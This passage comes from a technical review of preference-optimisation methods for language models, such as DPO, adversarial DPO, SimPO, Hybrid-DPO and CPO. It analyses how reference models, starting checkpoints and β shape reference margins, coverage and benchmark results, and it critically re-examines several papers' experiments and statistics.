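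However, the replies are not independent. Xu and colleagues' test set contains only 191 conversations, so the 772 prompts average about four per conversation, and a model that evades one question may well evade the next. If replies within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the interval for the method effect widens to about 0.9 to 14.3 points. Above a correlation of about 0.5, it would include zero. But every model answered the same prompts, and prompts that get evasive replies from one model tend to get them from the others. A paired analysis would use this to narrow the interval. We would need the individual replies to determine which effect is larger.

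The smaller gaps are less certain. The interval for the 2.8-point method effect on BAD coherence just reaches zero, even if we assume the replies are independent. The toxicity rates of 0.2% and 1.2% correspond to one or two replies and nine or ten replies out of 772. If the true rates were equal, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur about 4% of the time. DPO's lower toxicity is therefore probably real, but the evidence for it is only a handful of replies.

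GPT-4's verdicts are another source of error. Three graduate students labelled 300 of the replies, and Kim and Lee compared these labels with GPT-4's using the F1 score, which combines the share of positive verdicts that are right with the share of true cases found. The scores were 0.84 for coherence, 0.78 for toxicity and 0.70 for evasiveness. Agreement was lowest on evasiveness, where adversarial DPO's recipe has its largest advantage.

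The boundary between evading and refusing is hard to draw. In one of Kim and Lee's examples, the DPO model replies to a racist prompt that it would not respond to offensive language. The adversarial DPO model replies that the opinion is racist and that it doesn't want to hear it. Both decline to engage, but the second is blunter. If GPT-4 labels polite refusals as evasive more often than blunt ones, part of the measured improvement is a change of tone.

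### What the matched run leaves open

Kim and Lee trained each model with only one random seed because of the computing time required. SFT and preference training together took about 17 hours on four A100 GPUs, and labelling took another 12 hours. The intervals above account only for the choice of test prompts. A second training run could give a different evasiveness rate, and the table doesn't show how different.

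Comparing the two models trained without any toxic dialogue gives a rough idea of how sensitive evasiveness is to the SFT data. The one trained on the original Anthropic replies was evasive on 47.5% of BAD prompts, and the clean checkpoint on 35.1%. The paper does not clearly explain how their data differed, but this 12.4-point gap is nearly as large as the effect of the toxic start. The improvement may therefore have little to do with toxicity itself, and could come from the additional training data or the conversational style of BAD.

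Testing on BAD may also favour the toxic checkpoint. The split should keep the test conversations out of the training set, but the toxic checkpoint, unlike the clean one, was trained on thousands of examples of people provoking a chatbot. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the unsafe data may give a model extra "contextual information". This familiarity can't explain the advantage on BST, which has no provocative prompts.

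The difference in β and epochs also matters here. If Kim and Lee trained DPO from the toxic checkpoint with the settings they had chosen for the clean one, better tuning might have brought DPO's evasiveness closer to 33.9% and reduced the 7.6-point method effect.

It is also unclear whether the matched DPO run trained on the toxic replies. The table's caption describes "toxic" datasets as ones that contain toxic responses, which could mean that DPO trained on them too, perhaps as rejected replies. But the main text defines this run only by its starting checkpoint, and DPO's loss has no place for a third response, so DPO probably used the ordinary pairs and ignored the toxic replies. In that case the 7.6 points combine the effects of a new loss and additional training data, and DPO might have done as well with the toxic replies as extra rejected responses. If DPO did train on them, the comparison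 comes closer to isolating the loss. The results don't settle whether it did, because DPO's toxicity was low from the toxic checkpoint but even lower from the clean one, where it trained without toxic replies.

### The missing fourth run

Two methods and two starting checkpoints make four combinations, and Kim and Lee ran three. These are the evasiveness rates on BAD:

| | Clean checkpoint | Toxic checkpoint |
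|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.0% | 41.5% |
| Adversarial DPO | Not run | 33.9% |

Adversarial DPO's missing score from the clean checkpoint could change how much of the gap the starting model appears to explain. If the score were 48.4%, adversarial DPO would beat DPO by 7.6 points from either start. If it were 35%, the method alone would account for 21.0 of the 22.1 points, and the toxic start would add only 1.1. If it were 55%, the method would do almost nothing without the toxic start. The results in the table are compatible with all three scores.

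The run is missing because the clean checkpoint hasn't learned the control token, so it can't supply the toxic replies or the toxic reference. The toxic checkpoint could supply both instead, as stored text and stored log-probabilities, while the clean checkpoint supplied the initial weights and π_ref. This would differ slightly from Kim and Lee's method, because the toxic replies would no longer come from the model being trained, and Kim and Lee hypothesise that this matters.

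Two later works use the method's name or acronym but do not re-test it. Liu and colleagues' survey describes the toxic responses in one sentence, which does not discuss the change of starting checkpoint. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (2025) proposes a different method, also abbreviated ADPO, for models that handle both images and text. It trains the reference model to give good answers even when someone has altered the image to cause the worst possible response, and its loss applies such alterations while training the final model. The paper calls the variant with only the new reference AR-DPO and the variant with only the new loss AT-DPO. Together with ordinary DPO and the full method, these make up all four combinations of reference and loss.

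## How does the reference model shape what a method learns?

When Kim and Lee started DPO from the toxic checkpoint, they changed the initial weights and the reference model together, so we can't tell from their matched run which of the two made the model less evasive. The initial weights set the margins at the start of training, while the reference model helps determine the margins at which the loss is lowest.

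### The margin identity

The exact solution of the RLHF objective gives a simple rule for margins. Subtracting its logarithm for the rejected response from its logarithm for the chosen one cancels Z(x):

m_opt = m_ref + Δr/β

Here m_opt is the optimal model's margin and Δr is the reward gap, r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l). *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of DPO on this identity.

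Suppose the reward gap is 0.5, so that judges pick the chosen response about 62% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. At β = 0.1, the optimal margin is 5 above the reference margin, whatever the reference margin is.

| Reference margin | Optimal margin at β = 0.1 | Optimal margin at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +6 | +11 |
| −6 | −1 | +4 |
| −40 | −35 | −30 |

A model might have a margin of −6 after fine-tuning on bad responses. At β = 0.1, its optimal margin is −1, where the rejected response is about 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. Training can therefore reach the optimum of its objective and still leave the rejected response more likely.

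Halving β doubles the shift on every pair. It takes this pair to +4, but it also takes the pair that started at +1 to +11, where the chosen response is about 60,000 times as likely as the rejected one, even though more than a third of judges would pick the rejected one. Halving β also doubles the effect of errors in the reward gap. If noisy labels make the gap look 0.1 larger than it is, the optimal margin rises by 1 at β = 0.1 and by 2 at β = 0.05. A developer may need to accept these effects if the reference model ranks many pairs wrongly, but has little reason to if it already ranks most of them correctly. The best β therefore depends on the reference model, which may partly explain why Liu, Liu and Cohan found different best values for Mistral and Tulu 2.

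DPO has the same optimum if the data reflects how judges divide. Let z be β(m_θ − m_ref) and p the share of judges who pick y_w. Averaged over judges, the loss for the pair is:

−p · log σ(z) − (1 − p) · log σ(−z)

The expected loss has slope σ(z) − p, so it is lowest where σ(z) = p. The Bradley–Terry model sets p = σ(Δr), which puts the minimum at z = Δr and gives the identity again. However, many datasets contain only one label per pair, and the loss for such a pair has no minimum at any finite margin. In practice, conflicting labels on similar pairs, small learning rates and short training limit the margin.

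### How the gradient fades

Training rarely reaches the optimum, so the path matters as well. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the trained model's margin is −β · w, with the weight

w = σ(−β(m_θ − m_ref))

A pair with a larger weight has more influence on the update. In ordinary DPO, the trained model begins as a copy of the reference, so at the first step every pair has a weight of 0.5, whether the reference ranks its two responses correctly or badly wrong.

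The weight then falls as the trained model's margin rises above the reference margin. When the trained model's margin reaches 0, the two responses are equally likely. At β = 0.1, the weight at that point is 0.35 if the reference margin is −6, and 0.018 if it is −40. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls this premature satisfaction, because the pair loses influence before the model ranks it correctly.

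The problem's severity depends on the product of β and the reference margin. The paper illustrates it with β = 1, a reference margin of −3 and a trained margin of −1, which give a weight of 0.12. At β = 0.1, the same pair has a weight of 0.45, which has barely fallen. At β = 0.01, even the pair with a reference margin of −40 keeps a weight of 0.40 when its trained margin reaches zero. A smaller β also shrinks the whole gradient, but optimisers such as AdamW largely compensate for that, so a pair's weight relative to other pairs matters more than the gradient's overall size.

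The fading weight also lets DPO settle at its optimum. For the pair that ends at −1, judges favour the chosen response 62% of the time, and at the optimum each of those labels pulls with a weight of 0.38. The other 38% of labels pull the opposite way with a weight of 0.62, so the two pulls cancel.

Yang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 47 in the reference margins of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, so a margin of −40 is not extreme. Length probably explains much of this spread, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. For example, if two responses both average −0.8 per token, a chosen response of 250 tokens has a log-probability of −200 and a rejected one of 200 tokens has −160. The margin is −40, even though both responses are equally predictable per token. A negative reference margin is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to favour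 bad content.

### Losses without a reference margin

SimPO has no reference margin, so its weight is σ(γ − β(a(y_w) − a(y_l))), where a is the average log-probability per token and γ sets the required lead. In the length example, the two averages are equal, so SimPO treats that pair as a tie. The weight stays above 0.5 until the chosen response leads by γ/β per token, wherever the model started. ORPO's preference term fades similarly as the chosen response pulls ahead. Its fine-tuning term has no such weight, so it keeps raising the probability of the chosen response however large the margin becomes.

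For a direct comparison with DPO, *Mitigating Mismatch* uses a simplified reference-free loss, −log σ(β · m_θ), which leaves out SimPO's averaging over tokens and its required lead. These are the weights at β = 0.1 for a model that starts at the reference margin:

| Reference margin | DPO, first step | DPO, at margin 0 | Reference-free, first step | Reference-free, at margin 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
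| −6 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| −40 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The reference-free loss gives the most weight to the pairs the model ranks most wrongly. When the reward gap is 0.5, the loss has an optimal margin of +5, wherever the model starts.

The initial weights still matter. A model that begins at −40 has much further to go than one that begins at +1, and a single pass through the data at a small learning rate may not be enough. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO models stay close to their SFT checkpoints, which suggests that this is a practical concern. A bad start leaves SimPO and ORPO with more to unlearn, whereas in DPO it also lowers the margin needed for a low loss.

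### Hybrid-DPO

*Mitigating Mismatch* proposes a compromise called Hybrid-DPO, which replaces the reference margin with zero whenever it is negative:

L = −log σ( β · (m_θ − max(0, m_ref)) )

A pair with a reference margin of +1 is trained with ordinary DPO and still has an optimum of +6. The margins of −6 and −40 are both treated as 0, so each of those pairs has an optimum of +5, and their weights match the reference-free columns in the table. The full version also subtracts a constant of 10 from the margin difference to require a larger lead, and its reference is a model already trained with SimPO. The reported gains over DPO are therefore partly due to a different reference model.

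When the label and the reference disagree, the rule assumes that the label is right. If a labeller made a mistake and the reference correctly favours the other response, the pair's influence on training fades under DPO, but Hybrid-DPO pushes the model hard towards the worse response. *Mitigating Mismatch* acknowledges that this could amplify label noise.

Length may cause another problem. Hybrid-DPO initially gives the earlier pair, with its margin of −40, a weight of 0.98. It would give a second pair, in which the shorter response is chosen and the margin is +40, a weight of only 0.50, although the model has no token-by-token preference in either pair. Pairs in which the longer response is chosen would then have about twice the influence, which could push the model towards longer answers.

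### Does a bad reference separate DPO from RLHF?

Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim about negative reference margins. By the identity, the optimal model favours the chosen response only if

m_ref > −Δr/β

In the running example the threshold is −5, so a reference margin of −6 fails the test. Their main theorem is that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the data passes this test. They argue that when a pair fails, RLHF's target is still the optimum in the identity, while DPO only maximises the model's improvement over the reference.

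If the reference margin is −6, DPO's loss falls as the model's margin moves from −6 to −1, even though the model still favours the rejected response. A lower DPO loss therefore doesn't prove that the model ranks the two responses correctly.

But RLHF has the same problem, because the identity describes its optimum too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that RLHF would also favour the rejected response, and call this the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. They argue that the trade-off is at least transparent in RLHF, since a developer can examine the reward model and adjust β. That is a reasonable point about monitoring, but it doesn't show that the two methods have different optima.

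To show a difference, Yang and colleagues argue that DPO's optimal margin is infinite. This is true when each pair has a single fixed label, but it is equally true for a reference margin of +1, which meets their condition. When labels follow Bradley–Terry proportions, DPO's optimum is finite and equals RLHF's for any reference margin. Yang and colleagues use this finite value themselves when they compare DPO with their own method.

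The proof has the same gap. For a pair that fails the condition, it starts from RLHF's optimal model, raises the pair's margin slightly and shows that the DPO loss falls. This step relies only on the loss for a fixed label falling as the margin rises, and never uses the failed condition. In the running example, raising the margin by 1 lowers the loss from 0.474 to 0.437, both for the pair that moves from −1 to 0 and for the pair that moves from +6 to +7. The argument would rule out equivalence for good references too, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. When the calculation includes the 38% of judges who pick the other response, the same step raises the loss from 0.6628 to 0.6640 for both pairs, and RLHF's optimum is then also DPO's.

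Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, state the standard equivalence without any condition on the reference margin: if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, learning the optimal model amounts to learning the true preferences. They were not replying to Yang and colleagues, but the two papers can't both be right about the condition, and the algebra supports Kim and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' condition determines when the shared optimum ranks a pair correctly, not when DPO and RLHF differ.

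Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), changes the objective so that the optimal model favours the chosen response. It subtracts a margin inside the DPO loss, γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)), where γ sets the margin's strength. For a whole response with a log-probability of −200, 1/π_ref would be e²⁰⁰, so a working version presumably uses some normalised probability.

### Coverage

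*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a sounder reason to doubt that DPO and RLHF are equivalent in practice. The equivalence requires DPO's implied reward to be accurate for every possible response, but training can only make it accurate on average over responses like those in the data. Whether the two methods are equivalent in practice therefore depends on how well the data covers the responses that matter, and in the standard set-up the reference model generates that data.

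Song and colleagues' proof uses three possible responses, of which the reference model produces only two. Suppose each of those two has a reference probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0, judges like them equally, and β is 0.1. If DPO's implied reward is too low by 0.05 for both, the trained model gives each a probability of 0.5 · e^(−0.5), about 0.30. The remaining 0.39 goes to the third response, which nobody has rated. The margin between the first two is still correct, so the error doesn't change the loss. But the KL divergence from the reference is infinite, because the reference gives the third response zero probability.

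Online RLHF generates responses from the model during training, so it would produce the third response and incur the KL penalty. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β.

This leads to different requirements for the reference model:

- DPO and IPO need global coverage. There must be a constant C such that no model the method could learn gives any response more than C times its probability under the reference.
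- Online RLHF needs such a constant only for models within a limited KL divergence of the reference.

In both cases, the upper bound on the gap to the best model is proportional to the constant, which is never larger for online RLHF than for DPO.

These are worst-case results. Real language models give every response some probability, so C is finite but may be enormous. The proof shows that a bad model can satisfy DPO's accuracy requirement, but not that training would find one. The constant for online RLHF can also be very large. Song and colleagues offer some experimental support. Their method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO, measured on responses sampled from the model during training. On a summarisation task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1 and the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%, averaged over three seeds. With 2.8 billion parameters, the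 win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. *Mitigating Mismatch* also uses the abbreviation HyPO, but for the unrelated Hybrid-DPO.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that offline training does not inherently require wide coverage. They replace the logarithm in the DPO loss with a function, based on the chi-squared divergence, that penalises large departures from the reference more heavily. Their method, χPO, needs the reference to cover only the target model, the good model that training should match. They measure this coverage as the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from the target model π.

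For instance, if the target model splits its probability equally between two responses and the reference model gives one of them only 1%, the coefficient is about 25. If further fine-tuning raised that 1% to 10%, the coefficient would fall to about 2.8, and the number of preference pairs needed would fall with it.

Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work in a simplified linear setting. There, the guarantees for both DPO and PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, depended on covering every candidate model. This weakens the distinction between online and offline methods and suggests that the form of the penalty matters as well as where the responses come from.

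The starting model affects even methods that keep generating new data. Kim and colleagues analyse a version of DPO that repeatedly samples pairs from the current model, collects labels and trains on them. Each round improves coverage, so the next batch is more informative. In their linear setting, reaching an error of ε takes about C · log(1/ε) pairs, where C is higher when the starting model has worse coverage. Any offline method, which relies on a fixed set of pairs from the starting model, needs at least about C/ε² pairs in the worst case. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, these figures are 2.3C and 100C pairs. Ten times worse coverage raises both tenfold, but a dataset of limited size will become too small for the offline method first.

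Kim and colleagues note that when the preference pairs come from another model, that model's coverage is what matters. Changing the starting checkpoint then doesn't affect the pairs' coverage, though it still changes the reference margins.

### Which methods a change of start can favour

Different faults in a starting checkpoint disadvantage different methods. A checkpoint fine-tuned on bad responses has low reference margins, which lower the optimal margin for both DPO and online RLHF. Sampling new responses doesn't help, because the KL penalty still uses the same reference. In the running example, DPO's optimal margin from such a checkpoint is −1, compared with +5 for Hybrid-DPO and the simplified reference-free loss. From a checkpoint with a reference margin of +1, DPO and Hybrid-DPO both reach +6, while the reference-free loss stays at +5. If methods were ranked by final margin, changing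 the checkpoint would reverse the order of DPO and the reference-free loss.

A checkpoint can also rank pairs correctly but rarely produce good responses, perhaps because its fine-tuning data was narrow. If that checkpoint generates the preference data, methods that train on a fixed set of pairs are limited by its poor coverage of good responses, while methods that sample new responses can improve that coverage during training.

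Only experiments can show how much these effects change real scores. Win rates depend on the responses a model generates, and a model will almost never reproduce either response in a training pair word for word. A larger margin on those pairs may therefore do little to improve the answers users see.

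## What do experiments find when the reference model is swapped or degraded?

Changing only the reference model can raise or lower a DPO-trained model's score by several points. Liu, Liu and Cohan found this by keeping the initial weights fixed and taking the reference log-probabilities from other models. Other researchers have deliberately degraded the whole starting checkpoint, but this also changes the initial weights, so it is harder to attribute the result to the reference model.

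### Swapping only the reference

Liu, Liu and Cohan trained their Mistral and Tulu 2 SFT models on UltraFeedback with two stronger models as alternative references. These were Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scores 34.40. The table gives the length-controlled score for each pairing of model and reference at the best β they tried.

| Initial weights | Before DPO | Own SFT model as reference | Mistral-Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
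|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7.57 | 16.25 (β = 0.01) | 20.25 (β = 1) | 15.37 (β = 0.01) |
| Tulu 2 | 8.50 | 10.46 (β = 0.02) | 7.85 (β = 1) | 11.17 (β = 1) |

A stronger reference model did not always help. Mistral did slightly worse with Llama 3 70B as the reference than with its own SFT model. Tulu 2 scored lower after DPO with Mistral-Instruct as the reference than it had before DPO, and its output degenerated when β was 0.1 or lower.

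Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that the reference must resemble the model being trained, perhaps in its architecture or pretraining data. Mistral did best with a Mistral reference, and Tulu 2, which is built on Llama 2, did best with a Llama one. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it rests on only four pairings. With about 800 test prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 10% is about 1.1 points, so Tulu 2's gain of 0.7 points could easily be chance. Mistral's gain of 4.0 points is about twice the standard error of the difference, if we treat the two models' results as independent.

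The best β also changed, from 0.01 to 1 for Mistral with Mistral-Instruct as the reference, and from 0.02 to 1 for Tulu 2 with Llama 3 as the reference. If β had stayed at 0.01 after the swap, Mistral would have scored 17.18, a gain of 0.9 points instead of 4.0.

### Is the gain imitation?

Mistral's best score, 20.25, is almost the same as Mistral-Instruct's own score of 20.55, so DPO may have mainly taught the model to imitate its reference.

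Yang and colleagues show that as β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches max(0, m_ref − m_θ), which is zero once the trained model's margin, m_θ, reaches the reference model's margin, m_ref. If the reference is a copy of the initial model, the margins start out equal, so a very large β leaves almost nothing to learn. With a different reference model, a large β trains the model to match or exceed the reference's margins. This would explain why the best β was so much higher with Mistral-Instruct.

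At β = 10, Mistral with the Mistral-Instruct reference scored 18.74, 2.5 points above its best result with its own SFT model as the reference. At that β, a reward gap of 0.5 moves the optimal margin by only 0.05, so most of the improvement presumably came from the reference's margins.

However, neither model came close to Llama 3 70B's score of 34.40, so matching a strong model's margins on the training pairs does not transfer its ability to write good answers. In another test, Liu, Liu and Cohan used a DPO-trained Mistral model, which scored 16.24, as the reference for a new run from the SFT checkpoint. The best result was 16.75, again at β = 1. This half-point difference is too small to show that the new model was better than the reference.

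Fine-tuning Mistral on answers written by Mistral-Instruct would test the imitation explanation directly, but the paper doesn't report such a run. Whatever the mechanism, the extra points depend on training that Mistral-Instruct had already received from someone else. If one method used Mistral-Instruct as its reference and a rival used the SFT model, the benefit of that training would look like an advantage of the first method.

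### Loosening or removing the reference

Lowering β lets the model move further from the reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan measured how this affects ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

| β | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Mistral: score | Tulu 2: ranking accuracy | Tulu 2: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 43.5% | 7.57 | 43.9% | 8.50 |
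| 0.1 | 49.5% | 14.03 | 46.2% | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 51.3% | 13.29 | 48.3% | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 54.4% | 16.06 | 53.6% | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 12.36 | 68.0% | Degenerate |

Ranking accuracy keeps rising as β falls, but the score peaks and then drops. At β = 0.005, Mistral ranks 70% of pairs correctly but scores almost four points lower than at 0.01. A small β drastically changes the probabilities of a few tokens. The probability of the token that ends a response falls the most, and responses generally become longer.

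They also trained the same Mistral checkpoint with the simplified reference-free loss. Ranking accuracy reached 69.7%, but the model scored 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its answers were about twice as long. Both methods started from the same checkpoint and used a tuned β, so the starting checkpoint can't explain the gap. The result doesn't extend to every reference-free method. SimPO, for example, averages over tokens partly to control length.

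Tuning β also reversed the ranking of DPO and ORPO. Zephyr, an earlier model trained with DPO from this Mistral checkpoint at β = 0.1, scored 13.42, compared with 14.7 for ORPO and 16.25 for Liu, Liu and Cohan's tuned DPO. ORPO therefore leads by 1.3 points or trails by 1.6, depending on DPO's β. Both gaps are smaller than their standard errors, and ORPO's score came from a public leaderboard and was for a model that had not started from the SFT checkpoint. The comparison shows that ORPO's reported lead depended on a poorly tuned baseline, but it doesn't establish which method is better.

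### How rarely DPO corrects the reference

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's preference data, using three seeds each. In the one Pythia run they show in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly when validation loss was lowest. Training had mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already ranked correctly.

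They also derive how low the loss must fall before a pair is ranked correctly:

L_DPO ≤ −log σ(−β · m_ref)

With β = 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.44 before the model starts to rank a pair with a reference margin of −6 correctly, and to 0.018 for a pair with a margin of −40. The hardest pairs had much longer responses, which fits the effect of length on margins.

Ordinary SFT doesn't solve this problem. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on chosen responses, ranking accuracy hardly rose. They found this unsurprising because the model never learns that the rejected response is worse.

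Researchers disagree about how many pairs perfect training would correct. Chen and colleagues estimate that Zephyr's DPO model, which ranks 42% of pairs correctly on one dataset, would typically rank about 99% correctly if it reached the exact optimum. Yang and colleagues estimate that 45.5% of pairs would still be ranked incorrectly at the optimum for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1.

The datasets differ, but much of the disagreement probably comes from how each team measured the reward gap. Chen and colleagues infer it from the share of raters who preferred each response, so a unanimous vote implies an enormous gap. Yang and colleagues use reward scores, which shift the optimal margin by only 0.20 on average. At β = 0.1, that is a reward gap of 0.02, so judges would pick the better response 50.5% of the time. That is implausibly close to chance for pairs with a clear label, so the scores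 are probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale, in which case 45.5% is too high.

Ranking more preference pairs correctly doesn't necessarily lead a model to produce better answers. Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference margin in the DPO loss by factors from 0, which removes it, to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was near its starting weights, but as it moved further away, accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, as in Liu, Liu and Cohan's results at low β. Higher ranking accuracy is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

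### Damaging the starting checkpoint

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of a preference dataset. They then trained the damaged model on the remaining pairs with either DPO or their own method, CPO, and also used the damaged model as the reference.

The table gives AlpacaEval 2 results with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The second column is the estimated share of pairs on which the optimal model would still favour the rejected response.

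| Data used for damage | Pairs still wrong at the optimum | DPO: raw | DPO: length-controlled | CPO: raw | CPO: length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | Not reported | Not reported | 28.36 | 33.97 |
| 20% | 52.9% | 16.82 | 17.23 | 22.47 | 27.60 |
| 30% | 56.8% | 14.99 | 15.48 | 22.91 | 27.35 |
| 40% | 60.0% | 15.43 | 15.98 | 20.54 | 24.34 |

CPO beats DPO by 8 to 12 length-controlled points from each damaged checkpoint. Both methods started from the same checkpoint in each comparison, so the gap is a real difference between them as the researchers tuned them. It is less clear how much the damage contributed to the gap.

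Yang and colleagues write that stronger corruption made DPO worse, but DPO's scores don't fall steadily. They are lowest at 30% corruption, and the differences among the three scores are about the size of their standard errors. DPO also trained on less preference data as corruption increased (80%, 70% and 60% of the pairs), so any decline could partly reflect the smaller dataset.

The experiment also lacks a control that received the same amount of fine-tuning on chosen responses, which would let us separate the effect of bad responses from the effect of extra fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already undergone extensive training, and another epoch of SFT might have harmed it whichever responses it was trained on.

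The missing DPO score from the undamaged model is a bigger problem. Yang and colleagues do report one from an older judge, GPT-4 Turbo, which gave DPO 25.09 and CPO 26.57. But CPO's score rose to 33.97 in the later evaluation, so the two sets of results are not comparable. The answers must also have been different, because CPO's average answer length fell from 1,879 to 1,702, and a new judge can't change that.

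Tests of CPO's margin parameter γ allow a rough guess at DPO's missing score on the undamaged model, because CPO becomes DPO when γ is zero. At the two smallest values tested, 0.10 and 0.15, the undamaged model scored 26.46 and 26.32 under GPT-4.1. If DPO would also have scored about 26, CPO was ahead by nearly 8 points before any damage. DPO would then have lost 9 to 11 points from the damage, and CPO 6 to 10. On this guess, starting from a damaged model hurts DPO somewhat more, but most of the gap between the methods existed before the damage.

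CPO's better loss did not make up for a weaker starting model. CPO lost at least 6 points when training started from any of the damaged checkpoints, although Yang and colleagues describe it as robust.

### Ignoring the reference where it is wrong

A reference margin is negative when the reference model favours the rejected response, and Hybrid-DPO sets such margins to zero. To see how often this happens, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues) measured reference margins on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama 3 8B. The SimPO-trained version had negative margins less often than the pretrained and SFT versions, but still had them on about 45% of pairs.

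Their main result is an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across 12 scores. The full method also uses a SimPO-trained reference and requires a larger lead. The results from the Llama 3 8B SFT checkpoint show how much each part adds.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| DPO plus an SFT loss on chosen responses | 26.1% | 21.9% |
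| Hybrid-DPO, zeroing rule only | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Hybrid-DPO with the larger lead | 29.3% | 27.1% |
| Hybrid-DPO with the SimPO-trained reference | 33.2% | 32.5% |
| Full Hybrid-DPO | 34.7% | 33.6% |

The zeroing rule accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points between DPO and the full method. The SimPO-trained reference adds a similar amount, 4.4 points without the larger lead and 5.4 with it. This table doesn't include ordinary DPO with the SimPO-trained reference, so we can't tell whether DPO would gain as much. The full method did not merely copy its reference, since SimPO scored 30.7% in the same set-up.

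The comparison between DPO and the zeroing rule is well controlled. Both runs used the same SFT checkpoint as initial weights and reference, the same data, and the same settings, including β = 0.01. When a judge compared the two models' answers directly, it preferred Hybrid-DPO's 55.9% of the time, which is more than three standard errors above 50%. Ranking accuracy rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. (The two figures of 55.9% are a coincidence.)

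Yuan and colleagues' explanation for why the rule works is less certain. They blame the early fading of DPO's gradient, but as calculated earlier, this fading is slight at β = 0.01. A gain of 4.5 points is large for such a modest change in weights, so the experiment would be worth repeating with several seeds.

Yang and colleagues tested essentially the same zeroing rule, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It scored 23.86% under length control, compared with 33.97% for CPO. They don't report a DPO score from the same evaluation, so we can't tell whether zeroing improved on DPO.

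### When training on rejected responses may help

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, even though fine-tuning on rejected responses may damage a checkpoint. The aim is to reduce the squeezing effect, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes as DPO moving probability from nearly all responses to the most likely one.

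This happens because probabilities must sum to one. Suppose a model has an adjustable score for each of four responses and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. A gradient step that lowers the rejected response's log-probability raises every other score in proportion to that response's current probability, so the most likely of the other responses has its score raised most. The table shows one step of the same size in two invented cases.

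| Response | Unlikely rejection: before | Unlikely rejection: after | Likely rejection: before | Likely rejection: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely response | 60% | 68.3% | 40% | 49.6% |
| Good alternative | 30% | 25.3% | 30% | 33.7% |
| Another response | 9% | 6.2% | 10% | 9.2% |
| Rejected response | 1% | 0.2% | 20% | 7.5% |

When the rejected response starts at 1%, lowering it frees little probability, so the most likely response gains mainly because the good alternative loses probability. When the rejected response starts at 20%, the step frees enough probability for the good alternative to gain as well.

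DPO also raises the probability of the chosen response, and it gives a pair less weight as the margin between the two responses widens, so the effect is milder in practice than in this example. But *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, reports that the weight often doesn't shrink enough when the rejected response is already easy to tell from the chosen one.

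Fine-tuning on both responses makes the rejected one more likely before DPO begins. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* reports that other responses lose probability more slowly during DPO as a result. It also argues that both responses in a pair are often reasonable, so making both more likely helps the model produce a wider range of suitable answers. Kim and Lee's hypothesis about plausible toxic responses is similar.

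The proposal is compatible with Yang and colleagues' results because the two procedures affect the reference margin differently. Suppose a model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −58, a margin of −2. Fine-tuning on both might raise them to −45 and −43, leaving the margin at −2. Fine-tuning on rejected responses alone might raise the rejected one to −43 and the chosen one to −55, because the chosen one shares some of the rejected responses' style, and the margin would then be −12. With a reward gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1, DPO's optimal margin is +3 in the first case and −7 in the second.

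The source of the pairs also matters. The proposal is meant for pairs written by other models, whose rejected responses may be very unlikely under the model being trained. Yang and colleagues instead used a dataset that Meng and colleagues had built from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses. The model could already produce the rejected responses, so making them more likely offered little benefit to offset the lower margins.

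This explanation still needs a direct test. Researchers could fine-tune one model on chosen responses, rejected responses or both, for the same number of steps, and then run DPO on the same pairs from each checkpoint. Repeating this with pairs from another model would show whether the benefit depends on the rejected responses being unlikely at the start.

### Unlearning

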